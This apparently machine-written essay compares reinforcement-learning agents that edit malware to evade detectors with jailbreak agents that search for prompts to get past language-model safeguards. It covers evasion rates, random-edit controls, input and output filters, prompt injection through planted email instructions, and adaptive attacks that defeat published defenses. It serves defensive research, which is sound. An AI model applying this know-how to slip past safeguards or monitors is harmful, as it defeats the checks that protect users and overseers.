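# What learned malware evasion agents predict about learned jailbreak agents

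## Malware detectors and language model safeguards

A malware detector decides whether a file is malicious, and the safeguards around a language model decide whether to block a request or the model's answer. Attackers get past both by changing the input until the decision is wrong, and researchers have automated this in both fields. Since 2017 they have trained evasion agents, programs that learn by trial and error which edits make a detector label malware as harmless. Jailbreak agents, which came later, are models trained, or run in a feedback loop, to find prompts that make a language model produce what it should refuse.

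The malware research is several years older than the jailbreak research and has a record of which detectors held up and which defenses turned out to be weak. Its usefulness as a guide to language models depends on how similar the two problems are.

### How a detector reaches a verdict

Older antivirus software compares each file with a database of signatures taken from known malware, so it catches only malware that somebody has already collected. *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (Ling, Wu and colleagues, 2021) cites the security company Kaspersky's count of 360,000 malicious files a day at the end of 2020, over 90% of them in the portable executable (PE) format that ordinary Windows programs use. Signature matching is poorly suited to that volume, which explains the interest in machine learning, since a trained model can score a file that nobody has seen before.

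Saxe and Berlin (2015), in *Deep Neural Network Based Malware Detection Using Two Dimensional Binary Program Features*, describe such a detector from end to end. Their software first boils a program down to 1,024 numbers, its features. These come in four blocks of 256: a histogram of the file's bytes and of how disordered their surroundings are, the outside functions that the program imports, numerical fields from the file's packaging, and readable strings. A neural network turns the features into a score *s* between 0 and 1. A last step converts the score into the probability that the file is malware, by Bayes' rule:

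$$P(m \mid s) = \frac{p(s \mid m)\,P(m)}{p(s \mid m)\,P(m) + p(s \mid b)\,(1 - P(m))}$$

Here *m* stands for malware, *b* for benign, and *P(m)* for the share of malware among the files on a given network. The operator picks a threshold and blocks any file that scores above it.

Operators set that threshold high because of the term *P(m)*. Nearly all the programs on a working computer are harmless, so even a tiny error rate on harmless files can produce more false alarms than real detections. Saxe and Berlin counted about five previously unseen programs per machine per day. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, 1,000 machines would produce about five false alarms a day. Their detector caught 95% of malware at that setting, so if one new program in 1,000 were malicious, roughly half of its alarms would be real. At a false alarm rate of 1%, only about one alarm in eleven would be real, even if the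 detector caught all the malware.

In *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues (2018) point out that a conservative threshold lets through files that are more likely malicious than not. At the threshold of 0.9 used in their experiments, a file that scores 0.85 passes. An attacker can therefore evade detection by making the detector slightly less confident that a file is malicious, without making the file look benign.

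### Reading a file and running it

Saxe and Berlin's detector uses only static analysis, which examines the file on disk without running it. Dynamic analysis means running the program in a sandbox, an isolated machine, and recording which files it accesses, which settings it changes and what it contacts over the network.

Static analysis takes little computation and can be done before the file runs. It is weak because the attacker controls how the file looks and can compress or scramble its contents. Anderson and colleagues also mention that static detection is undecidable in general, so no procedure can return the right verdict for every possible program.

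Behavior is harder to disguise than appearance, but malware can behave differently in a sandbox than on a victim's computer. Some malware checks for signs of a sandbox and, if it finds them, does nothing incriminating. Saxe and Berlin note that much other malware fails to run there for ordinary reasons, such as a missing component. Malware can use similar checks to choose victims. According to *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025), much ransomware from Russian groups stays inactive on a machine with a Cyrillic keyboard. The two methods of analysis, reading a file and running it, also overlap. Ling and colleagues list several features that analysts can extract either way, such as the sequence of calls a program makes to the operating system.

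### Real programs and feature vectors

A classifier works on numbers computed from a program, not on the program itself, and this makes attacks harder. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) formalizes the distinction. The problem space $\mathcal{Z}$ contains the real objects, here programs. The feature space $\mathcal{X}$ contains vectors of numbers, and a feature mapping $\varphi: \mathcal{Z} \to \mathcal{X}$ turns each program into a vector. A feature-space attack starts with a malicious program's vector *x* and looks for a change $\delta$ that makes the classifier label $x + \delta$ benign. This is often easy for an attacker who knows the model's internals, because they can use calculus to find which direction to change *x*.

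Turning a feature vector back into a program is difficult because, for software, $\varphi$ is typically neither invertible nor differentiable. In the import block of Saxe and Berlin's features, for example, a hash function sorts the imported functions into 256 counters. To lower one counter by one, an attacker must delete an import, but the counter does not show which one, and the program may crash without it. The vector that fools the classifier may therefore match no working program. The attacker can instead build the nearest program that works, but its features may differ slightly from the plan, and the detector may then catch it. Pierazzi and colleagues call these unplanned differences side-effect features. Ling and colleagues therefore dismiss attacks that stop at an "adversarial PE feature" as unrealistic. Anderson and colleagues describe an Android attack with reported evasion rates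 between 50% and 84% that never generated a malicious file.

In a problem-space attack, the attacker applies a transformation *T* to a real program *z*, aiming to make the classifier label $\varphi(T(z))$ benign. Pierazzi and colleagues list four things to specify for any such attack: the transformations available to the attacker, the behavior they must preserve, how plausible the result must look to a human analyst, and which routine clean-up steps, such as dead-code removal, it must withstand. Whether two programs behave the same is again undecidable in general, so in practice a suite of tests is used instead of a proof.

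That list does not include a limit on how much the attacker can change. Research on fooling image classifiers usually sets one, because the altered picture should look the same to a person. Pierazzi and colleagues argue that such a limit matters less for software, where the attacker can alter much of the file as long as it still works.

### Learning from verdicts alone

Reinforcement learning suits an attacker who cannot look inside the detector. At each step *t* an agent receives a state $s_t$, a description of its current situation, and picks an action $a_t$ according to its policy $\pi(a \mid s_t)$, which assigns a probability to every available action. The environment then returns a reward $r_t$ and a new state. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected value of

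$$R_t = \sum_{i \ge 0} \gamma^i r_{t+i}$$

where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. An early action that earns nothing by itself can still gain probability if it tends to lead to a reward some steps on.

In malware evasion, the state is a summary of the current file. Each action is a functionality-preserving edit, one that doesn't change what the program does, and the agent is rewarded when the detector classifies the file as harmless. The agent needs only the detector's verdict (label-only access), not a gradient or a score. Because it edits real files, it doesn't have to convert changes in feature space back into a file. A jailbreak agent fits the same scheme, with the conversation so far as the state and the next prompt as the action. Its reward is harder to determine, because a person or an automated judge has to decide whether the model's answer was in fact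 harmful.

### Refusals, filters and jailbreaks

Developers first train a language model to predict text from an enormous corpus, then fine-tune it to follow instructions and refuse some of them. In refusal training, they show the model requests it should decline, together with suitable responses. Williams-King and colleagues compare this to retrofitting security onto a finished building plan, because the model can already act on far more inputs than the fine-tuning examples can cover.

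Developers can also put separate classifiers around the model. An input filter screens the prompt before the model answers, and an output filter screens the answer before the user gets it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system with both, trained on synthetic examples that follow a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The output filter checks the answer as the model writes it, so it can stop a harmful answer no matter how unusual the prompt was. The input filter also screens for prompts designed to get around the output filter.

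Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, define a jailbreak as a text input that gets past such safeguards and draws harmful content out of the model. Most users never send one, so detectors again have to find a rare event. Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025), who build such defenses at Cisco, report in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* that operators need very low false alarm rates and that the low base rate of attacks makes detection even harder. The base rate problem carries over from malware without any experiment, because Bayes' rule applies to any rare event. The Cisco team also uses YARA, a pattern-matching tool made for identifying malware, to block newly reported attack prompts until a retrained classifier is ready.

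### Which part corresponds to which

Language model safeguards can be loosely matched to malware defences. The input filter corresponds to static analysis, since both judge an input before it has any effect. The output filter corresponds to dynamic analysis, since both judge the effects. Refusal training corresponds to a malware classifier hardened by adversarial training, in which the classifier is retrained on correctly labelled inputs that fooled it.

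An output filter has an advantage over a sandbox. Malware can recognize a sandbox and behave well there, then behave badly on the victim's machine, whereas an output filter examines the very answer that the user would receive. But the filter doesn't observe what anyone does with that answer, so a harmful reply in disguised form can pass as harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers* already had similar trouble, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) replaces the input filter with an "exchange classifier" that reads each piece of the answer together with the conversation that led to it. This is neither static nor dynamic analysis, and the nearest equivalent in malware detection is probably a detector that combines features of both.

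Refusal training is a worse match for a malware detector. The detector is separate from the computer that would run the malware, and fooling it doesn't weaken the malware. But a language model's refusals come from the same network that would write the harmful answer. This can have two effects with no real equivalent in malware evasion. A prompt garbled enough to prevent the refusal may also spoil the answer, and retraining the model to refuse more can make it less useful for other tasks.

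Success is harder to judge for a jailbreak than for an edited malware file, which a researcher can run to see whether it still works. Rando and colleagues stress that "harmful" has no formal definition for text, so researchers commonly ask another language model to judge, and many implementations count any answer short of a refusal as a successful attack, even when its content is harmless. Rando and colleagues also observe that jailbreak research places no meaningful bound on the input, because a model should never produce harmful content, whatever the prompt. They regard this as a break with the past, and it is one compared with image research, but less so compared with malware research, because malware authors were never confined to small changes either. Text also doesn't have the same gap between features and real objects as malware, since a person can type almost any sequence of words.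 But rewording a prompt can change what it asks for, so the original request may be lost.

Language model filters, like malware detectors, face theoretical limits. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball and Gluch, 2025) proves that there are language models for which no efficient prompt filter works, because an attacker can easily construct harmful prompts that no such filter can tell from benign ones. It also identifies a natural setting in which filtering outputs is computationally intractable. These results resemble the undecidability of static malware detection, but they concern limits on computing effort, and the first covers only some models. They give little reason for pessimism about filters in practice, since Saxe and Berlin's detector caught 95% of the malware in its test even though static detection is undecidable.

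### Earlier comparisons

Several people have worked on both problems. Hyrum Anderson, first author of the 2018 evasion paper, also co-wrote *Tree of Attacks* (2023) with Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, in which one language model refines prompts against another. Konstantin Berlin, who built the 2015 detector with Joshua Saxe, co-wrote the Cisco paper with Paul Kassianik, who also worked on *Tree of Attacks*. Saxe worked at Invincea Labs and was chief scientist at the security company Sophos before moving to Meta, according to the biography printed with Saxe's talk *Burning questions in AI security*. Saxe was at Meta from summer 2022 to February 2026 (Saxe, 2026, *What it was like working on LLMs and security at Meta (2022-2026)*), and while there worked with Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues on LlamaFirewall, a set of open-source guardrails for AI agents. This overlap probably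 helps to explain why malware methods appeared in language model security so quickly, though it doesn't show that the two fields' results will match.

Williams-King and colleagues have made the most explicit comparison with computer security in general. They draw six analogies, but only one, about malware that behaves differently inside a virtual machine, concerns malware detection. Four others compare prompt injection with memory corruption, the search for jailbreaks with the search for unknown software flaws, and both safety fine-tuning and reward hacking with problems in internet routing. They use the last to recommend formal methods wherever failure could be catastrophic. From these analogies, they predict that attackers will keep winning until more principled defenses exist, and that controlling models in the long run and specifying their rewards will be hard.

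Williams-King and colleagues base the first prediction on the argument that a new jailbreak takes far less effort to develop than a new defense, so defenders cannot stay ahead. They cite a stock phrase telling the model to disregard its instructions, which overrode system prompts on OpenAI's leading models for 22 months. That was good evidence about the models of 2022 to 2024, but it is weaker evidence about filtered systems, because human testers took 100 hours to find the one jailbreak that defeated the exchange classifier across all the test questions. Defenders can also change the difference in effort, as Williams-King and colleagues themselves say.

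Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher known for breaking defenses, draws a more pessimistic lesson from image classifiers in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. Researchers wrote over nine thousand papers in ten years on images altered to fool a classifier, and made very limited progress. In one demonstration, Carlini takes a published defense from a leading security conference and changes a single character in its evaluation code, and the classifier's accuracy falls from 92% on ordinary images to 5% under attack. Images were the easy case, because attacks had a clear goal and could be searched for automatically. For language models, nobody can write down a function that equals 1 exactly when an answer gives bomb-making instructions. Carlini says text might be easier to defend because there are far fewer possible inputs, but doubts that anyone could tell. Carlini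 can check an image defense in two days, but thinks nobody knows how to check a language model defense.

Malware falls somewhere between text and images. It is discrete, like text, and the attacker usually cannot follow a gradient back to a working file, but it has a fairly clear test of success, as images do. That makes it a closer precedent for jailbreaks than images are, though perhaps a slightly too favorable one. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier on Security, 2026) treats attacks on language model systems as a new class of malware, but it bases this on what the attacks do once inside, not on how they evade detection.

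A malware result counts as carrying over to language models only if the same mechanism pushes the outcome in the same direction and the measurement comes from an adaptive attack, one designed or tuned with knowledge of the defense it faces. The percentages need not match, since they depend on the data and the attacker's budget. The mechanism matters because similar outcomes can have unrelated causes. For example, retraining might lower attack success in both fields, but the malware classifier might only have learned to spot marks that the attacker's editing software leaves in files, a danger that Anderson and colleagues raise about their own retraining. That result would be informative about jailbreaks only if jailbreak prompts carried similar marks.

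Requiring an adaptive attack excludes a lot of published work. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) criticizes the common practice of testing language model defenses on fixed collections of old jailbreak prompts, which makes robustness look easier to achieve than it is. Saxe and Berlin's malware detector suggests how much old attacks can inflate results. It caught 95% of malware when they split their files at random, but 68% when they trained it on older programs and tested it on newer ones, even though presumably nobody had written the newer programs to evade it.

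## How a malware evasion agent learns

An evasion agent learns by repeating a short loop of edit, verdict and reward on many malicious files. An attempt ends when the detector labels the file harmless or the agent has used up its edits for that file. With practice, the agent comes to favor the edits that tend to lead to a reward.

Agents of this kind have evaded detectors at rates from about 10% to nearly 100%. Those rates are a poor measure of learning, because an attacker who picks edits at random will also succeed if the list contains powerful edits and the detector is weak. The difference between the trained agent's rate and the random one's is more informative, but some studies never measured it.

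### The loop as a decision process

Researchers write the loop as a Markov decision process, the standard model of a task in which each choice affects the next. Let $z_t$ be the program after *t* edits, and let $d(z)$ be the detector's label for a program *z*: 1 for malicious, 0 for harmless. The process has five parts, $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, r, \gamma)$:

- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states. The state $s_t$ is the summary of $z_t$ that the agent receives.
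- $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions, here the attacker's capability set, the full list of edits the attacker can make.
- $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ is the probability that edit $a_t$ turns state $s_t$ into state $s_{t+1}$. It is a probability because many edits leave details to chance, such as which bytes to add.
- $r$ is the reward. In the simplest version, $r_t = \rho$ if $d(z_{t+1}) = 0$ and $r_t = 0$ otherwise, where $\rho$ is a fixed positive number.
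- $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards.

An attempt that succeeds on its *k*-th edit therefore has a total value of $\gamma^{k-1}\rho$, and a failed attempt is worth nothing. If the agent may make at most *H* edits per file, training tries to maximize

$$\rho \sum_{k=1}^{H} \gamma^{k-1} \Pr(\text{first success at edit } k)$$

With $\gamma = 1$, the sum is the chance of evading the detector within *H* edits. A smaller $\gamma$ gives more weight to successes that take fewer edits.

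The agent can learn this in several ways. Value-based methods such as deep Q-learning use a neural network to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the expected total reward from making edit *a* in state *s* and then continuing as usual. They favor the edit with the highest estimate. Policy-based methods directly adjust the probability of choosing each edit. Actor-critic methods do both, and use the estimates to judge whether an edit turned out better than expected.

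"Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Malware evasion fits this imperfectly, because the summary leaves out much of the file and the agent cannot observe the detector's internals. In *SoK*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to security, and argue that most security tasks are only partially observable. They found that some part of the decision process was missing or unclear in 39 of the papers, and that it misrepresented the task to some degree in 23. Such errors can affect the results. For example, if the summary doesn't register an edit, the agent cannot tell whether it has already made that edit.

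### The 2018 agent and random edits

Most later work builds on or criticizes the agent that Anderson and colleagues trained in 2018. Its target was a gradient-boosted detector, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. Anderson's team trained the detector on 100,000 files and chose a threshold at which it caught about 90% of malware with about 1% false alarms.

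The state was a list of 2,350 numbers describing the file's headers, sections, imports, strings and bytes. For convenience, Anderson and colleagues gave the agent the same features that the detector used, and they expected this to produce better results than a real attacker would get. The agent chose among roughly ten kinds of edit, such as renaming a section or compressing the whole program. It chose only the kind of edit, and the details were random, because a separate action for every possible detail would have made the list of actions unmanageably long. The agent learned by an actor-critic method.

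The agent could make at most ten edits per file, because in a long attempt it is hard to work out which edit earned the reward. Early trials with longer attempts had also encouraged the agent to keep repeating the same edit. This could fool the detector, but it would have given defenders an obvious new signature to look for.

Anderson and colleagues trained four agents, each on a different collection of malware and each with a budget of 50,000 edits. Only 1.2% to 4.9% of the training edits produced an evasion, so rewards were rare. They then tested each agent on 200 files that neither it nor the detector had trained on. As a control, they picked edits uniformly at random from the same list, again up to ten per file. They left out files that the detector had missed before any editing.

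| Malware collection | Evasion, agent | Evasion, random edits | Median edits per success, agent | Median edits per success, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General (VirusShare) | 24% | 23% | 2 | 2 |
| Ransomware | 12% | 9% | 1 | 1.5 |
| Virut (a virus family) | 10% | 9% | 4 | 5.5 |
| BrowseFox (adware) | 19% | 18% | 1.5 | 2.5 |

One percentage point here is at most two files, so chance alone can easily produce a gap of three or four points, and none of the four differences is convincing by itself. The agent's lead averages 1.5 points across the four collections, which chance could also explain. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) reports a lead of about two points in its overview of evasion tools.

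The agent may still have learned something, because in three of the four collections its successes took fewer edits than those of random choice. Random choice has an advantage under these rules because it gets ten tries and needs only one to work. If one of ten kinds of edit fools the detector on a given file, ten random picks will include that edit with probability $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%. If two kinds work, the probability is 89%. An agent that knows the right edit in advance can't succeed much more often, but it can succeed with fewer edits. The detector's main weakness was also easy to find, since compressing the program was the most common successful edit for both the agent and random choice in three of the four collections.

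The same software can look far more impressive without the random control. *A Comparison of Adversarial Learning Techniques for Malware Detection* (Louthánová, Kozák and colleagues, 2023) tested it against well-known antivirus products and measured an average evasion rate of 44%, ranging from 19% to 67% by product. The software beat the four other methods tested, and the paper concluded that it had the greatest practical potential, but none of those methods was random editing with the same software. The software also shrank the files by about 149,000 bytes on average, probably because its editing library rebuilds much of the file whichever edit the agent picks. Some of the evasion may therefore have come from the library rather than from anything the agent had learned. Other tests have found that several of the software's edits usually break the program.

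A second control is to count how many files evade detection without any edits. Anderson and colleagues excluded such files, which can matter a great deal. In Košťál and Jureček's study, EMBER, a gradient-boosted detector that researchers often use as a target, flagged only 42.1% of the unedited malware in one of the two source collections.

### Rewarding the wrong edits

In *MAB-MALWARE*, Song, Li and colleagues (2020) reran the 2018 software on 5,000 files against EMBER and MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes. The evasion rates were almost identical with and without learning, so they concluded that the agent had learned nothing that usefully guided its choices, and set out to explain why.

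Their main evidence came from testing which edits each successful attack needed. Whenever an edited file evaded the detector, their software removed the edits one at a time and resubmitted the file after each removal. If the file still evaded the detector, the removed edit had been unnecessary. In most cases only one or two edits mattered.

The 2018 agent had no such check, so every edit in a successful attempt received credit. Suppose the eighth edit caused the evasion and the first seven did nothing. The *t*-th edit receives credit of $\gamma^{8-t}\rho$, so when $\gamma$ is close to 1, the seven useless edits get nearly as much as the one that worked. The error should shrink with enough data, since useless edits also appear in many failed attempts, but the four agents each had only 619 to 2,444 successes to learn from.

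Song and colleagues also thought the agent was solving a harder problem than it needed to. Ten kinds of edit in ten positions make ten billion possible sequences, but the order seldom matters. For example, renaming a section and then removing debugging information gives the same file as doing it the other way round. The agent also learned only which kind of edit to make and filled in the content at random, so it couldn't reuse content that had worked.

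MAB-Malware instead treats choosing edits as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a row of slot machines with unknown payout rates. The player has a limited number of plays and must divide them between machines that have paid well and machines that are still largely untested. In MAB-Malware, each machine is an edit together with its content. There is no state, so a machine's estimated payout doesn't depend on the file or on earlier edits.

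To choose a machine, the program uses a method called Thompson sampling. It represents its uncertainty about the payout rate $\theta_m$ of machine *m* by a beta distribution:

$$\theta_m \sim \text{Beta}(1 + \text{successes}_m,\ 1 + \text{failures}_m)$$

Before each play, the agent draws one random value from every machine's distribution and picks the machine with the highest value. A new machine has a wide distribution, so its value is sometimes the highest and the agent tests it. A machine with eight successes and two failures has a distribution with an average of 0.75, so the agent picks it often. The agent credits an edit with a success only if the edit passes the removal test, so useless edits get no credit.

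This design suits the problem because it has little to learn. It estimates one payout rate per machine, while the 2018 agent had to estimate the value of each edit in every situation it might face. Ignoring the file would be a serious handicap if different files needed very different edits, or if edits worked only in combination. Apparently, neither was true often enough with the detectors of 2020 to outweigh the benefit of faster learning.

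MAB-Malware evaded EMBER on 74.4% of files, MalConv on 97.7%, and the static scanners of three commercial antivirus products on 32% to 48%. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, and the commercial ones cover only part of each product. When Song and colleagues ran 30 edited ransomware samples on machines with the full products installed, two products blocked them. The third let all 30 run when it was offline but detected them when it was connected to its maker's servers.

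To separate the effect of learning from the effect of the edits, they also tested choosing edits at random from the same list. Against the research detectors, the bandit did much better than random choice, while a method that plans whole sequences of edits did barely better. Against two of the commercial products, the bandit's evasion rate was only 8% to 9% higher than that of random choice. Against the third, the bandit was faster at first but ended up about level. Most of the success against commercial products therefore came from the edits themselves, and an attacker could have achieved it without any learning.

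Agents that do plan in sequence can learn, too. *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* — to give its findings their proper weight — 

includes a random control of the same kind. This 2023 paper describes three learning algorithms that chose among ten kinds of edit, with label-only access to EMBER and a summary of the file that did not copy the detector's features. On 2,000 test files, the best agent evaded EMBER 53.84% of the time, against 36.88% for random choice from the same list with the same limit of 50 edits. Even the weakest agent, which had only 20 edits per file, reached 46.75%.

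A gap of 17 points on 2,000 files is far too large to be due to chance. It is less clear why learning worked here when it had barely helped in 2018, since the edits, attempt length, algorithm and amount of tuning had all changed. The best agent had reached 90.38% on the files used to select it, which means that much of its apparent skill was specific to those files. Its advantage was also specific to the detector, since random edits did better against commercial products.

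Other high rates are harder to interpret. *MERLIN* (2022) reports evasion rates against EMBER of 67% with one learning algorithm and 80% with another. Košťál and Jureček cite 98.67% for a newer tool, MalwareTotal, against 76.52% for MAB-Malware in a similar time. But MalwareTotal has the widest range of edits of all the tools they tested, so its lead could come from a better policy, a better list of edits, or both.

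### The same edits with and without a policy

An experimenter can separate the two only by giving every attacker the same list. McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale for Android malware in *REPLICANT*. Several of them had also worked on the review of security research, which warns against crediting a policy with gains that come from its environment.

In the experiment, the attacker edits a malicious app by adding fragments of code from harmless apps. This changes the features that a detector measures without removing anything the malware needs. The attacker has between 1,739 and 4,804 fragments to choose from, depending on the feature space.

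The agent, REPLICANT, decides at two levels. It first chooses whether to submit the app to the detector or modify it further, and if it chooses to modify, it then picks a fragment. The program rules out fragments that would add nothing new or conflict with earlier ones. Evasion earns a large reward, while each modification and each rejected submission carries a small penalty, so the agent learns to keep both to a minimum.

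The agent trains against a surrogate, a detector that the attacker controls, and then attacks a target detector that returns only a label. It may submit each app at most 20 times. McFadden and colleagues built both surrogates and targets from seven classifiers, three feature spaces and two training periods, which gives $7^2 \times 3^2 \times 2^2 = 1{,}764$ pairings. They repeated the experiments with ten random seeds. The test apps came from the year after the target's training data, and all the classifiers had detected them before the agent edited them.

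The random attacker had the same fragments, rules and budget as REPLICANT, but chose at random what to add and when to submit. Across all pairings of surrogate and target, REPLICANT evaded the target on 78.8% of apps and the random attacker on 59.4%. When the two shared a classifier design, a feature space and a training period, the rates were 96.6% for REPLICANT and 62.6% for the random attacker.

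An untrained attacker acting at random would therefore have achieved about three quarters of REPLICANT's overall success rate. That share comes from the capability set, the rules that exclude pointless edits, and the detectors' weaknesses. The learned policy added 19.4 points overall, which closed nearly half of the gap between random play and complete success. In the matched pairings it added 34 points and closed about nine tenths of the gap.

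The comparison also included the bandit design from MAB-Malware, adapted to Android. It falls between the other two, since it learns which edits tend to work but ignores the particular app:

| Target classifier (matched pairings) | REPLICANT | Bandit | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 99.1% | 98.0% | 74.2% |
| SecSVM | 98.2% | 94.1% | 54.3% |
| Random forest | 93.3% | 76.2% | 70.7% |
| DeepDrebin | 96.5% | 72.4% | 57.9% |
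| RAMDA | 99.9% | 95.5% | 82.6% |
| HCC | 98.7% | 96.3% | 81.6% |
| DRMD | 90.2% | 66.7% | 16.8% |
| Average | 96.6% | 85.6% | 62.6% |
| Average over all 1,764 pairings | 78.8% | 71.2% | 59.4% |

Across all pairings, REPLICANT gained 19.4 points over random play and the bandit gained 11.8. So knowing which edits are good in general was enough to get more than half of the benefit. The rest presumably comes from adapting to each app and timing the submissions, though the two designs differ in other ways too.

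How much learning helped depended on the detector. Against HCC, random edits worked on 81.6% of apps, and REPLICANT added only 17 points. Against DRMD, which was itself trained by reinforcement learning, random edits worked on 16.8% of apps and REPLICANT on 90.2%. Someone who tested only with random edits would have thought DRMD by far the most robust of the seven detectors and greatly overestimated its resistance to a trained attacker.

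REPLICANT's lead over random play also shrank when the detectors were weaker for other reasons. On malware from the detectors' own training year, it led by 70.0% to 46.2%. On malware from three years later, which the aging detectors handled worse, it led by only 95.4% to 87.6%. The labeling rule also affected success rates. The main experiments count an app as malware if at least two antivirus engines flag it. With a threshold of four engines, the random attacker's success rose from 59.4% to 81.8%, a bigger change than learning had made. Evasion rates from different studies therefore can't be compared directly, even if the attackers are identical.

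The comparison with rival attacks needs more caution than the comparison with random play. Three earlier Android attacks scored 65.2%, 61.5% and 56.6%, so only the first was well ahead of random play. The other two rely on the target's confidence scores, but in this test they had to use the surrogate's. AdvDroidZero, which scored 61.5%, also couldn't handle the full capability set and used a list of 662 edits instead.

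Among the older reinforcement learning designs, three based on deep Q-learning scored between 56.6% and 59.7%, no better than random play. One of them was the design from *MERLIN*, which had done well against EMBER. This is weak evidence against Q-learning itself, because the designs came from Windows research, where agents usually choose from short lists, and here they faced thousands of options. They also had 1,000 training attempts each, while REPLICANT had 25,000 (50 rounds of 500). McFadden and colleagues equalized the attackers' access to the target and, with one exception, their edits, but not their training. Random play needs no training, so this difference doesn't affect the comparison with it.

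### A control for jailbreak agents

The malware results suggest that jailbreak research should compare any learned attacker with an untrained one that can reword, frame and follow up a request in the same ways, and that gets the same number of attempts per request. The same judge should decide whether each attacker succeeded, since a lenient judge would raise either attacker's success rate.

For a jailbreak agent, the proper control, equivalent to random edits to malware, is the same model before its attack training, given the same instructions. The agent usually starts as a language model that can already rephrase a request in many ways, so beating random text would only show that it can write.

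Repeated attempts can hide learning in language models just as they did in 2018. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is $1 - (1-p)^n$. Suppose training doubles *p* from 5% to 10%. After 20 attempts, the untrained attacker has succeeded on 64% of requests and the trained one on 88%. After 100 attempts, both are above 99%. Real attempts aren't fully independent, but the effect should be similar, so researchers should report success rates for several numbers of attempts, including small ones.

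If the malware pattern holds for jailbreak agents, training will add little against weakly defended models, because untrained attackers already get through, and much more against well-defended models. The DRMD result also implies that a low success rate for untrained attackers is poor evidence that a safeguard will resist trained attackers.

The bandit's success is less likely to carry over in full to jailbreaks. It depended on edits that work alone and in any order, and single prompts built from interchangeable parts may work the same way. In a conversation, a good follow-up depends on the model's last answer, so ignoring the state hurts an attacker more than it did with malware.

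## Learned jailbreak agents and the defenses tested against them

A jailbreak agent runs much the same loop as a malware agent. A model proposes a prompt, the target responds, and a judge scores the response. In a search attack, the proposing model uses the score to revise its prompt, but its weights never change. In reinforcement learning, the score also updates the weights, so training on one request can improve the model's prompts for the next. Researchers use both methods to test defenses, and some results that seem to be about learned attackers come from search alone.

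Malware and jailbreak agents differ most in what they start with. The 2018 malware agent started with no information about files or detectors and could make about ten kinds of edit. A jailbreak agent starts as a language model trained on a vast amount of human writing, including a lot of persuasion and deceit, and it can propose any text it can write.

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) gives some idea of how much that head start helps. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before somebody else does. The researchers tested over 600 pairings of attacker and target. None of the attackers had been trained to attack, but the researchers had removed their refusals because models with safety training tend to decline such work. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam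 for language models. Success correlated more strongly with scores in subjects such as psychology and philosophy than with scores in science and engineering.

For each target *t*, they fitted a curve of the form

$$\text{logit}(\text{success rate}) = \alpha_t + \beta_t\,\big(\text{logit}(c_a) - \text{logit}(c_t)\big)$$

where $c_a$ and $c_t$ are the exam scores of the attacker and the target as fractions, and $\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. This gives an S-shaped curve, on which success falls quickly once the target outscores the attacker. Four early Llama models resisted better than their scores predicted, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to heavy safety training. The models differ in many ways, so the correlations don't prove that knowledge of psychology is what helps. But they do suggest that jailbreak agents get stronger whenever someone releases a better language model.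 Malware agents that choose from a short list of edits get no such benefit.

Reinforcement learning came into this field early. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, trained a language model to write test inputs, with a classifier to predict the reward. As *DiveR-CT* (2024) describes the objective, the attacker $\pi$ tries to minimize the safety score *s(y)* of the target's answer *y* to a prompt *x*, while staying close to natural language:

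$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\left[-s(y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the model before attack training, and the last term penalizes the agent for drifting away from it. The penalty keeps the prompts readable, but it also keeps them close to what the original model would have written. Lack of variety remained a problem for years. OpenAI observed that automated red teamers often repeated known strategies or produced novel attacks that didn't work. The 2018 malware agent similarly tended to repeat one edit.

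### Twelve published defenses

Much of the evidence on how defenses fare against adaptive attackers comes from *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nicholas Carlini and 13 co-authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. The team tested 12 published defenses, using the attacks that seemed most likely to work against each. The four kinds of attack were reinforcement learning, search, human attempts, and a gradient method that uses the model's internals to adjust a prompt. The human attempts came from a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

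The defenses fall into four families. Prompting defenses add instructions or markers around the text the model reads. Training defenses fine-tune the model on known attacks. Filters are separate classifiers that look for attacks. Secret-knowledge defenses run a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

The team tested only two of the 12 defenses, RPO and Circuit Breakers, against jailbreaks. They tested the other ten against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the model will read, such as an email, to make it do something its user didn't ask for. Prompt injection is arguably the closer parallel to malware evasion, because success is easier to check. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks that the team used for eight of the 12, a program can check whether the agent carried out the attacker's task.

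The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the 12 defenses. The table gives specific figures where available, from either the original evaluation or the team's own test with a fixed set of attacks.

| Family | Defense | Automated attacker | Original or fixed attacks | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Search | As low as 1% | 95% or more |
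| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Search | As low as 1% | 95% or more |
| Prompting | RPO | Reinforcement learning; gradient | – | 98%; 96% |
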